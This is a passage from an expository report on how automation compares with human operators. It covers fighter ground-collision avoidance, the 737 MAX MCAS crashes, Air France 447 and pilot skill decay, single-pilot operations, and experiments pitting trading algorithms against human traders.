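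None of these analyses adjusts for airline, region and aircraft age at once. Together they make it likely that envelope protection has prevented losses of control, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole 91%.

### Auto GCAS

The case for Auto GCAS rests on a simpler comparison, because the pilot has often stopped flying the aircraft. Hard turns in a fighter can drain the blood from a pilot's brain until the pilot passes out. Other pilots lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

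The US Air Force had a working ground-avoidance system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's magazine, describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began reviewing that decision in 2003. The earlier analysis had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. When Mapes included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

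The system uses satellite positioning, the aircraft's motion and a stored terrain map. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with the ground. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control.

A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second, or about 490 knots. In a 5 g pull, about 4 g bends the path upwards, because 1 g supports the aircraft's weight. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of *v*²/4*g*, about 1,600 metres, and loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 metres, before it is level. If rolling upright takes one second, it loses another 177 metres. The system therefore does not need to act until the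 aircraft is about 650 metres (2,100 feet) above the ground, plus a margin for error. If it acted three seconds earlier, it would take over about 530 metres higher and interrupt dives that fighter pilots fly on purpose.

Shapiro lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. This makes sense because pilots can override the system, and they would soon stop using it if it interfered with their low-level attacks.

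Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 1 in 560, but only in situations like those the testers chose to fly.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so Lockheed Martin may have counted a later save. An earlier article from the laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, and dated the latest confirmed save to July 2020.

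Shapiro describes how the Air Force recognised one save, though none of these sources formally defines the term. A student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16 then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student had woken up or the automatic system had taken over until they watched the cockpit display recording after the flight.

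Counting a save therefore means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly safe for an unconscious pilot with seconds left, but less certain for a distracted one, who might have looked up in time. An F-16 can pull up to 9 g, so an alert pilot could still escape by reacting slightly later than the system does. The system's late activation leaves little time for such an escape, though, which strengthens the claim that it saved the aircraft.

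Avoiding the ground is difficult almost entirely because there is so little time to act. The terrain does not react to the aircraft and is already mapped. Auto GCAS mostly has to fly better than a pilot who is unconscious or looking elsewhere, so it can succeed without outflying an attentive one.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Certification rules require that a pilot pull harder to get closer to a stall, so Boeing added MCAS to restore the expected feel.

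MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also tilt the tail. But five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high. These movements could add up, and two full ones without correction could bring the tail close to the end of its travel.

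The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In an earlier design, MCAS also needed a high g reading before it would act, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended the system to lower speeds, where the tail has to move further for the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the limit, and it also dropped the g requirement, so a single faulty sensor could set off a much larger movement.

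Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual but relied on pilots to deal with a false activation. It expected them to recognise that the tail was moving by itself, a fault they had trained for, and to flip two switches that cut power to its motor. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that they would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

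On 29 October 2018, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta was reading about 21 degrees too high. From take-off the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew received warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. When they raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

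The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used the cut-off switches and flew on to Jakarta. They too needed several minutes to find the answer, even though an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit and free to watch and think. Some people in the industry still took the flight as proof that competent pilots could handle the fault.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and the crew did use the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still at take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel almost impossible to turn. When the crew restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died about six minutes after take-off. IATA's *Safety Report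 2019* records that the two accidents led to the grounding of every MAX.

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail's movement without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A real crew had to work out which of several warnings mattered. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian final report on flight 302 gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed. Both arguments can be right, because better flying might have saved the flight, but the safety of the design still depended on an average crew quickly diagnosing the problem amid several warnings.

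The crews faced two of the four kinds of complexity, novelty and lack of time. Because MCAS did its routine job without trouble, the relevant comparison is how well people and machine perform together when something fails. Whether MCAS itself "failed" depends partly on the definition. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) reports a broad definition from Sebok and Wickens that covers software glitches, hardware breakdowns and unintended uses. On the MAX, the sensor broke down, and the software did what its designers had specified for a high reading.

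Boeing redesigned the system, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it moves the tail only as far as the pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. The FAA also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator. Boeing's figures to the end of 2025 show no further loss of a MAX.

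### Which design choices mattered

The obvious difference between the A320's system and MCAS is how they check their input. The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, so its computers can reject one that disagrees with the other two. The revised MCAS uses two, so it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty sensor, and it switches off when they disagree.

Extra sensors reduce the danger but do not remove it. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles soon after it left Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. It lost about 4,000 feet. The captain levelled off by holding the stick back, and the crew later switched off some of the computers supplying the false data.

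The Lufthansa crew were at about 31,000 feet, whereas both MAX crews were close to the ground. The Lufthansa captain's normal reaction, pulling back, was also enough to hold the aircraft level. On the MAX, pulling back worked less and less well as MCAS moved the tail further, and the pilots had to flip a pair of switches early to stop it. How much a system can do before the pilot understands what is happening therefore matters as much as how often it errs.

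The direction in which a system moves the aircraft during a false activation also matters. If Auto GCAS activates when it should not, the aircraft climbs for a few seconds and the pilot gets control back. When MCAS activated falsely, it repeatedly pushed a passenger aircraft's nose down toward the ground.

Finally, switching off some systems does little harm. Without MCAS, an airliner's control column is slightly lighter in a situation that most crews never meet, so little would have been lost by disabling it whenever its data looked doubtful. But an F-16 pilot who has blacked out loses the last chance of survival if Auto GCAS stays off. Boeing's original design accepted the risk of a false activation for a small benefit, whereas the Air Force's designers put "do no harm" first even in a system that could save a pilot's life.

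## Air France 447 and pilots' skills after years of automation

On 1 June 2009, the speed sensors failed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and within about a minute the co-pilots had stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Researchers have cited the accident as a sign that automation is weakening pilots' flying skills, and several teams have tested this claim.

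### From cruise to stall

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), gives a second-by-second account based on the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

The captain went to rest as the aircraft was about to cross a belt of tropical storms, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. He left no instructions for crossing the storms. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, as his deputy, although that pilot had 2,936 hours of experience and his colleague had 6,547.

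About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, three forward-facing tubes that measure speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the system that controls engine power disconnected. The flight control computers switched to a back-up mode called alternate law, in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, though the pilots still get a spoken stall warning.

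A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The right-hand pilot moved the stick almost fully from side to side to level the wings, and also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. BEA later simulated the flight without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its height would hardly have changed.

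A climb like this uses up speed. An aircraft moving through the air at 470 knots loses nearly 80 knots in gaining 3,000 feet if its engines only balance the drag. At 35,000 feet an aircraft has little speed to spare, because it already cruises close to the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning.

The left-hand pilot realised that they had lost their airspeed readings. He read out fault messages, noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The right-hand pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The right-hand pilot selected full power and kept pulling back on his sidestick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

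The captain returned to the cockpit about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

### Why the crew did not recover

In their first hours of training, pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, so the BEA could only suggest explanations for what they did.

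Some of these concern the cockpit. The computers had detected the blocked probes, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made the pilots afraid of flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and reappeared several times. During the stall warning, following the bars would have meant holding the nose well above the horizon.

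The stall warning was confusing. It had sounded twice at the start, for less than a second each time, and the crew may have taken it for a false alarm. Later, when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

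Other explanations concern training. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator in the year or so before the accident, the right-hand pilot only four months before. The procedure is to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine power, which keeps the aircraft safe whatever the speed display shows. But the exercise produced none of the fault messages that filled the screen on flight 447, and in the simulator the pilots expected the failure. Neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

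The BEA therefore blamed missing training more than lost skill. The right-hand pilot seems closer to the later generations of operators Bainbridge worried about, who had little experience of doing the job by hand, than to a case of skill decay. Long-haul work also gave him little practice, with only 16 landings in 368 hours of flying in the six months before the accident.

The crew's task was hard because of novelty and lack of time, two of the four kinds of complexity. The accident is an example of how people and automation perform together when the automation fails. It is weak evidence about how the autopilot compares with a pilot, because the autopilot had disconnected before the crew lost control.

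### Crews who lost their speed readings and kept control

BEA studied 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and every crew kept control. Unintended changes of altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet, and five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning. Readings were continuously invalid for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds in these cases, whereas the probes on flight 447 gave false speeds for about a minute.

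None of the 13 crews carried out the procedure for unreliable speed, and four did not recognise the problem. In a separate set of 17 similar events, many pilots remembered the stall warning but thought it inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. The crew of flight 447 differed in pulling the nose up for so long. In a partly similar event in 2003, the pilots of a Brazilian A330 reacted to iced probes with violent movements of the controls, but they pushed the nose down each time the stall warning sounded.

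Thirteen recoveries are too few to show that the risk was small. Even if one crew in five lost control in such an event, 13 crews in a row would recover about 5% of the time.

### An experiment with 16 Boeing 747 pilots

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested pilots' skills directly in an experiment published in 2014. They built on a 1971 study in which people learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their manual control skills, meaning reading instruments and moving the controls, survived well. Their cognitive flying skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and spotting a faulty instrument, deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots don't stop flying, but they leave much of this work to automation, so the NASA researchers expected a similar pattern.

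In one study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of 17,844 flying hours, flew a full-motion simulator. Each flew with a second pilot who followed instructions but gave no advice and did not point out mistakes.

In the test of manual skills, the pilots flew a programmed route on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, and then by hand without it. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or off the scale of the course indicator.

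Errors were fairly rare except in the missed approach, a busy manoeuvre in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. When the pilots flew the final approach without any help, they missed none of 48 altitude assignments and three of 48 speed assignments. In the missed approach, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and two of 32 with it. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle. The researchers concluded that the manual skills were mostly intact but a little rusty.

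To test navigation, the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to use radio beacons, as crews did before the computers arrived. All 16 had learned this method early in their careers, and none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Their mistakes came later, when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next:

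- 7 of 16 (44%) misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing
- 6 did not fly the published heading for the missed approach
- 4 failed to set the correct final approach course
- 3 descended below the minimum altitude

Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of the errors the researchers recorded.

Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument failures and secretly switched off the system that would normally have announced them.

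| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All speed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

In the third failure, which resembled the one on flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false speeds until the stall warning sounded. Most eventually worked out what was wrong, but half the group triggered the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose and only five added power. The pilot of flight 447 instead added power and raised the nose.

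Roughly every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often during the speed failure (correlation 0.76). Mind wandering was not linked to manual flying errors.

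The researchers suggested that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. This fits the results, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also did not ask what the pilots were thinking during the failures. And pilots who find navigation difficult for some other reason might also pay less attention.

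The comparison between the two sorts of skill has a further weakness, since nobody knows how these 16 pilots would have done on the same tasks at the start of their careers, or how pilots who had always navigated by beacon would do. Some of the gap may be due to harder tasks rather than a greater loss of skill. The failures were also harder to handle than most real ones, with a silent colleague and no fault alerts. Still, the result is worrying, because a crew must recognise a misleading instrument when the automation cannot.

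### Recent practice and hand flying

European researchers have found more loss of manual skill than NASA did. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one airline. The airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled them for the test as part of their duties, because volunteers tend to be better than average. Late in a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and the pilot had to fly the approach by hand.

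Seven of the captains (26%) strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the first officers (7%). Those counts are small, but the captains' typical deviation from the correct path was also more than twice as large as the first officers'. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers had averaged 16.6.

But the captains were also about 20 years older, had left flying school two decades earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Any of these differences could explain part of the result. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann dealt with some of them by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, made up of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. They found that fleet type predicted performance best, with long-haul pilots doing worse, and that recent practice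 mattered more than total experience or time since flying school. Since the long-haul groups included first officers as well as captains, age and rank are unlikely to be the main explanation. Aircraft type might still be part of it.

Ebbatson had reached a similar conclusion in work published in 2009 and 2010. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, hand flying in the few weeks before the test influenced performance more than the total hours a pilot had accumulated. Ebbatson expected the effect to be stronger among long-haul pilots, and the later results support this.

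The NASA and European findings differ less than they appear to. NASA counted a course error only when the deviation went off the instrument's scale, while Haslbeck used the licence limit, which was about half as wide. Pilots can become noticeably less precise without making many gross errors. NASA found no link between recent practice and manual performance, but with only 16 pilots it could easily have missed a moderate one.

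A report for the FAA, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), examined how cognitive skills change when pilots stop flying altogether. Of its 24 participants, all qualified on the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320, eight were still current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Each flew seven simulated scenarios. Knowledge of how the flight management and autopilot systems work seemed to fade more easily than other knowledge. The ability to collect and combine information and make estimates suffered more than the ability to plan, predict and communicate.

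These results agree with NASA's that mental skills are vulnerable, but they measure the effect of time away, not of automation. The skills that faded included the ability to understand the automation. The differences were also modest. Pilots who had been away longest gathered and combined information slightly less often, and the researchers concluded that time away was not the only cause. With eight people in each group, a few unusually good or bad pilots could change the results.

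None of these studies tested the same airline pilots before and after years of automated flying. Researchers could run a shorter study by testing pilots just before they move from short-haul to long-haul work and again a year or two later. Without such a comparison, there is good evidence that a lack of practice weakens hand flying, but only suggestive evidence that automation itself erodes cognitive skills.

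### Accident reviews and pilots' own reports

Accident investigators have found similar problems, but their evidence is weaker. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a China Airlines crew whose first officer was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards a landing when he accidentally selected the mode for climbing away. The crew reduced engine power but then switched on the autopilot, and failed to notice that it was adjusting the tail to raise the nose. An FAA team on human factors worried that such events were a sign that crews more widely were having difficulty with increasingly automated cockpits.

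The A300 crew misunderstood the automation, which is different from having forgotten how to fly. A review of accidents also leaves out the flights on which a crew met the same problem and dealt with it, so it can be used to identify a danger but not to estimate how common it is.

According to the BEA, an internal Air France review done before flight 447 crashed had found that some long-haul pilots and some recently trained ones flew poorly, and had noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. Such a review draws on events that had already gone wrong, so it has the same bias as an accident review.

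Pilots' opinions of their own skills are even less reliable. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Gillen in which pilots performed below certification standards in a simulator and rated their flying more highly than their performance justified. Surveys are more useful for finding out what pilots practise. In the NASA experiment, 11 of the 16 pilots said they sometimes flew without the autopilot but with the flight director. The researchers thought this was probably not enough to keep their instrument-reading skills sharp, because the flight director works out the steering for the pilot.

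### More practice, and practice at being surprised

Almost everyone who has studied the problem recommends some form of extra hand flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed extra training for long-haul crews, or letting pilots alternate between long and short flights. The NASA researchers wanted pilots to get more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, perhaps on cheap computer simulators. They also wanted pilots to monitor the automation more closely but, like Bainbridge, doubted that people can keep this up. The FAA report suggested training pilots to assess their own skills.

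The BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from a stall, including at high altitude, and argued that training should include surprise. Pilots in a simulator usually know which failure is coming, whereas the crew of flight 447 had to work out what had happened while startled. Air France added simulator sessions in the summer of 2009 that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall.

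None of these studies tested a remedy by training one group of pilots and comparing it with another. More of the usual training may not be enough. The crew of flight 447 had recently done the relevant exercise. In the NASA experiment, the seven pilots who said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three failures than the others, perhaps because airlines train for the same few familiar faults.

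Better cockpit design could help pilots without relying on their memory. BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider a specific alert for unreliable speeds, a visual stall warning and a display of the angle of attack. It also wanted the flight director to disappear or give correct guidance during a stall. The probes were easier to fix. Air France had begun replacing the model fitted to flight 447, and modified its first aircraft the day before the flight left Rio. It had replaced all the probes of that model by 11 June 2009.

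EASA's test pilots later tested the multiple-probe failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed its existing severity rating of "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Test pilots who know what to expect may cope much better than a tired crew at night, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary pilots would manage.

### What a second pilot contributes

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during parts of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the idea using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that it cannot currently be shown to be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. EASA commissioned the work, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

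A second pilot notices when the first falls ill. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which this took 90 seconds on average. The second pilot can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask questions, whereas cameras and heart monitors are less accurate, especially when the first pilot is only partly impaired. The second pilot also catches mistakes. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace this checking in all the situations a pilot might meet.

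A sleeping pilot is a poor backup, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research. One of the simulator experiments found no effect on crews' performance when a problem woke the resting pilot, but few people took part, and the crews reported difficulty working together again. In the other experiment, most participants did not stick to the planned recovery time before the woken pilot resumed work. The length of the trial shifts was also a problem, since they lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

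The manufacturers had not shared full details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well the systems would work. They concluded that equal safety remains unproven, which is weaker than finding that one pilot is more dangerous. Dubois reported in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that the study had tipped the balance towards keeping two pilots.

Flight 447 supports the researchers' concern about waking a colleague, since the emergency lasted less than five minutes. The captain had been away for only about ten minutes, yet he could not make sense of what he found when he returned. The accident also shows the limits of having a second pilot. The left-hand pilot noticed the climb and gave the right instruction, but then went back to the fault messages and assumed that his colleague would follow it. In the dark, he could not easily see that his colleague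 was still pulling back on his own stick.

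## Trading algorithms against human traders

Pilots and their automation share the goal of a safe flight. Traders compete, so a trading program often profits at another trader's expense, and other traders can respond by changing what they do. Every market therefore has one of the four kinds of complexity, other parties who react. Trading can also involve many variables and, after news breaks, very little time to act.

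### What the programs do

Some trading programs only carry out a decision that a person has already made, so they don't need to estimate what the shares are worth. A pension fund that offered a million shares at once would push the price down, so its program sells them in small pieces over hours or days. Suppose the price was $50 when the fund decided to sell, and the program got an average of $49.90. The sale cost the fund 10 cents a share, or $100,000. A program that got an average of $49.95 would have halved that cost.

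Other programs quote one price at which they will buy and a higher price at which they will sell. A program that buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01 earns the spread, the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask. It can lose money if the price moves before it changes its quotes. Its quotes make the market more liquid, meaning that people can more easily trade large quantities without moving the price.

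A third group of algorithms trades on forecasts, buying what they expect to rise and selling what they expect to fall. Forecasts that are usually right do not guarantee a profit. A program that is right six times in ten, gaining $1 each time it is right and losing $2 each time it is wrong, gains $6 and loses $8 over ten trades, for a net loss of $2.

Profit is also different from benefit to the market. If a program buys from somebody who wants cash and sells to somebody who wants shares, all three can gain. But if news raises a share's value to $80 while a trader is still offering to sell at $50, a program that buys before the trader can cancel the offer gains $30 a share at the trader's expense. A claim that machines trade better than people could be about profit, accuracy or benefit to the market, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

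### Robots against people in the laboratory

Most exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade happens whenever a buyer's price reaches a seller's. In a laboratory version, the experimenter tells each buyer the most they may pay for a unit and each seller the least they may accept. A buyer with a limit of $2.00 who pays $1.70 earns 30 cents. The experimenter knows every limit, which nobody does on a real exchange, and can therefore calculate the total gains available and how much each trader captured.

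In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das and colleagues at IBM reported the first experiment in which people traded against software agents in such a market. The agents consistently made significantly larger gains than the people. This surprised the researchers because earlier markets with only people or only agents had both come close to perfect efficiency, which seemed to leave little room for either to do better.

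One of the agents used a method called Zero Intelligence Plus (ZIP). Its inventor, Dave Cliff, wanted the simplest program that would make a market behave as it does with human traders, not one that would beat them. Each ZIP agent has a limit price and a profit margin. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review on the British government's website, gives the example of an agent with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10%, which asks $2.20 if it is selling and bids $1.80 if it is buying.

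The agent then adjusts its margin in response to other trades. Suppose the buyer is bidding $1.80 and sees a unit sell for $1.70. A seller has accepted less than its bid, so it can bid lower. If it moves 30% of the way towards the price it has just seen, it bids $1.77, and its margin rises to 11.5%. If the next trade is at $1.95, it risks being outbid, so it moves 30% of the way up and bids about $1.82, with a margin of 8.8%. It never bids more than $2.00. The full version adds small random variations and smooths the changes, but it does not forecast prices or model the other traders.

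In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff (2011) repeated the IBM experiment with netbooks. In each of nine half-hour sessions, six people traded alongside six agents, and each person had an agent counterpart with identical limits. The agents made 20% more profit than the people on average. The gap was 9% for ZIP and 27% for the best agent, a newer design that adjusts how eagerly it bids. The agents earned slightly more than they would have if every unit had traded at the price that balances supply and demand, so some of their profit came from people's mistakes. The people had no professional experience of electronic trading.

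The robots' advantage depended on their settings and the market's rules. When the experimenters made the market more realistic by having client instructions arrive throughout the session, people won. Cartlidge and Cliff traced this partly to the robots being set to accept the best available price whenever the spread fell below 15% of the price, instead of the intended 1%. Once this was corrected, the robots won again. De Luca pointed out in *Why Robots Failed* that the robots were also handicapped because each could keep only one order open, while people could keep several. In 24 sessions in Madrid, economics students never beat robots that could also handle several orders.

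In a later experiment in Wuhan, 746 students traded in markets that varied in the number of sellers and the speed of the agents. Fast ZIP agents acted about once a second and slow ones about every five seconds. In a balanced market, with three people and three agents on each side, the fast agents earned more than people with the same limits when buying but less when selling. People did better than the slow agents when buying and about as well when selling.

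The fast agents did worst when they should have had the most power. A fast agent that was the only seller, or one of two, facing six human buyers captured very little of the available gain because it conceded too quickly. In a simplified example, a lone seller with a cost of $2.00 asks $3.00, while the buyers hold out at $2.20. Each time the seller acts, it moves its price 30% of the way towards the buyers' price. After ten seconds, a seller that acts every second asks $2.22, while one that acts every five seconds still asks $2.59. The example shows that speed can hurt a trader whose opponents are willing to wait. The real agents differed in more than speed, however, since the slow ones also ignored rejected bids and the fast ones did not.

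### Who keeps the gains

The contests between people and agents measure which of them earns more. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports an experiment at the University of Essex and two other universities that also measured whether the market as a whole did better. Participants traded an asset that some of them valued more than others did, and the researchers released news about its value during trading. The largest trader in each market was a person, a program that posted offers, or a program that only accepted other people's offers.

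| Largest trader | Share of possible gains realised | Effect on the average human trader |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 35% | (baseline) |
| Program that posts offers | 60% | None |
| Program that accepts offers | 43% | Lower profit |

The program that posted offers made the market work better, mostly by bringing prices closer to the asset's true value, so that the asset went to the people who valued it most. But the program kept almost all of the extra gain. The program that accepted offers did not significantly change the total gain. It took out-of-date offers after the news, as in the $50 example above, and earned 49% more profit than the program that posted offers, so a firm choosing on profit alone would pick the one that did less for the market.

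Both programs also made prices more accurate and less volatile. Researchers who study real exchanges often rely on such measures because they cannot observe what an asset is worth to each trader. In this experiment, these measures improved even when the human traders were worse off. However, the programs narrowed the earnings gap between people who did well on a reasoning test and the rest, from 15% at the median in the all-human markets to 6% with a program in the market.

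In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave students in Melbourne simple trading robots to use as they liked while still trading by hand, in a type of market that often produces price bubbles. Bubbles were as large and as common as in sessions without robots, and in the early rounds spreads were wider and sudden price crashes and surges more frequent. The researchers had expected fewer bubbles because they thought choosing a robot in advance would make people think harder about the asset's value.

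On average, people who used robots earned no more than those who did not, but people who used a robot and also traded by hand earned more. Trading alongside a robot is different from overriding it, which is seldom a good idea according to the quantitative trader E.P. Chan, whose advice opens the paper. The participants chose whether to do both, so those who did may have been better or more active traders.

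Corgnet and colleagues defend using students who play for small sums on the grounds that professionals have produced the same kinds of bubbles in laboratory markets. These markets are a poorer guide to events that are unlikely to occur in a short session, such as the 2010 flash crash.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Records from real exchanges cover professional traders, but to compare humans with algorithms, researchers have to find people and programs that do similar work. Liaudinskas's *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading* does this using two years of trades on the Copenhagen stock exchange, which labels each account as human or algorithmic. It studies the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold on to losing ones. The price a trader paid for a share doesn't help predict its future price, so a trader who cares only about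 future profit should ignore the purchase price.

He measured the effect as the share of gains a trader had realised by the end of the day minus the share of losses. A trader who has sold three of ten winners and one of ten losers scores 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. He matched 52 algorithms with 126 people who traded about as often, most of them at large international banks. The algorithms realised 32% of their gains and 30% of their losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people realised 22% of their gains and 14% of their losses. In an earlier version, *Human vs. Machine* (2022), which matched the traders differently, the gap was larger for people and again close to zero for algorithms.

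Liaudinskas used the weather to test whether the people had sound reasons for selling winners, because earlier research links more comfortable temperatures to better mood and clearer thinking. On mornings colder than usual in the trader's city, the effect among people was 21% stronger an hour after the market opened. The algorithms did not react to the weather. Cold mornings are unlikely to change the best trading strategy for people but not for similar programs, so some of the effect is probably psychological.

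Of the 146 algorithms on the exchange, 25 showed the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares sooner than losing ones. They did so because their strategy was to buy shares that had fallen and sell shares that had risen, and this strategy made money. People who showed the effect did worse than people who did not. Selling winners can therefore be profitable for a program that has evidence that prices will reverse, but costly for a person who only feels that they will.

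The study compares machines alone with people alone and measures a habit, so it doesn't show that the algorithms earned more. It also covers 2016 and 2017, when most trading programs followed fixed rules. In *When Machines Beat Bias*, a summary on the blog of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, Liaudinskas warns that programs that learn from data could pick up human biases.

### Forecasting share prices

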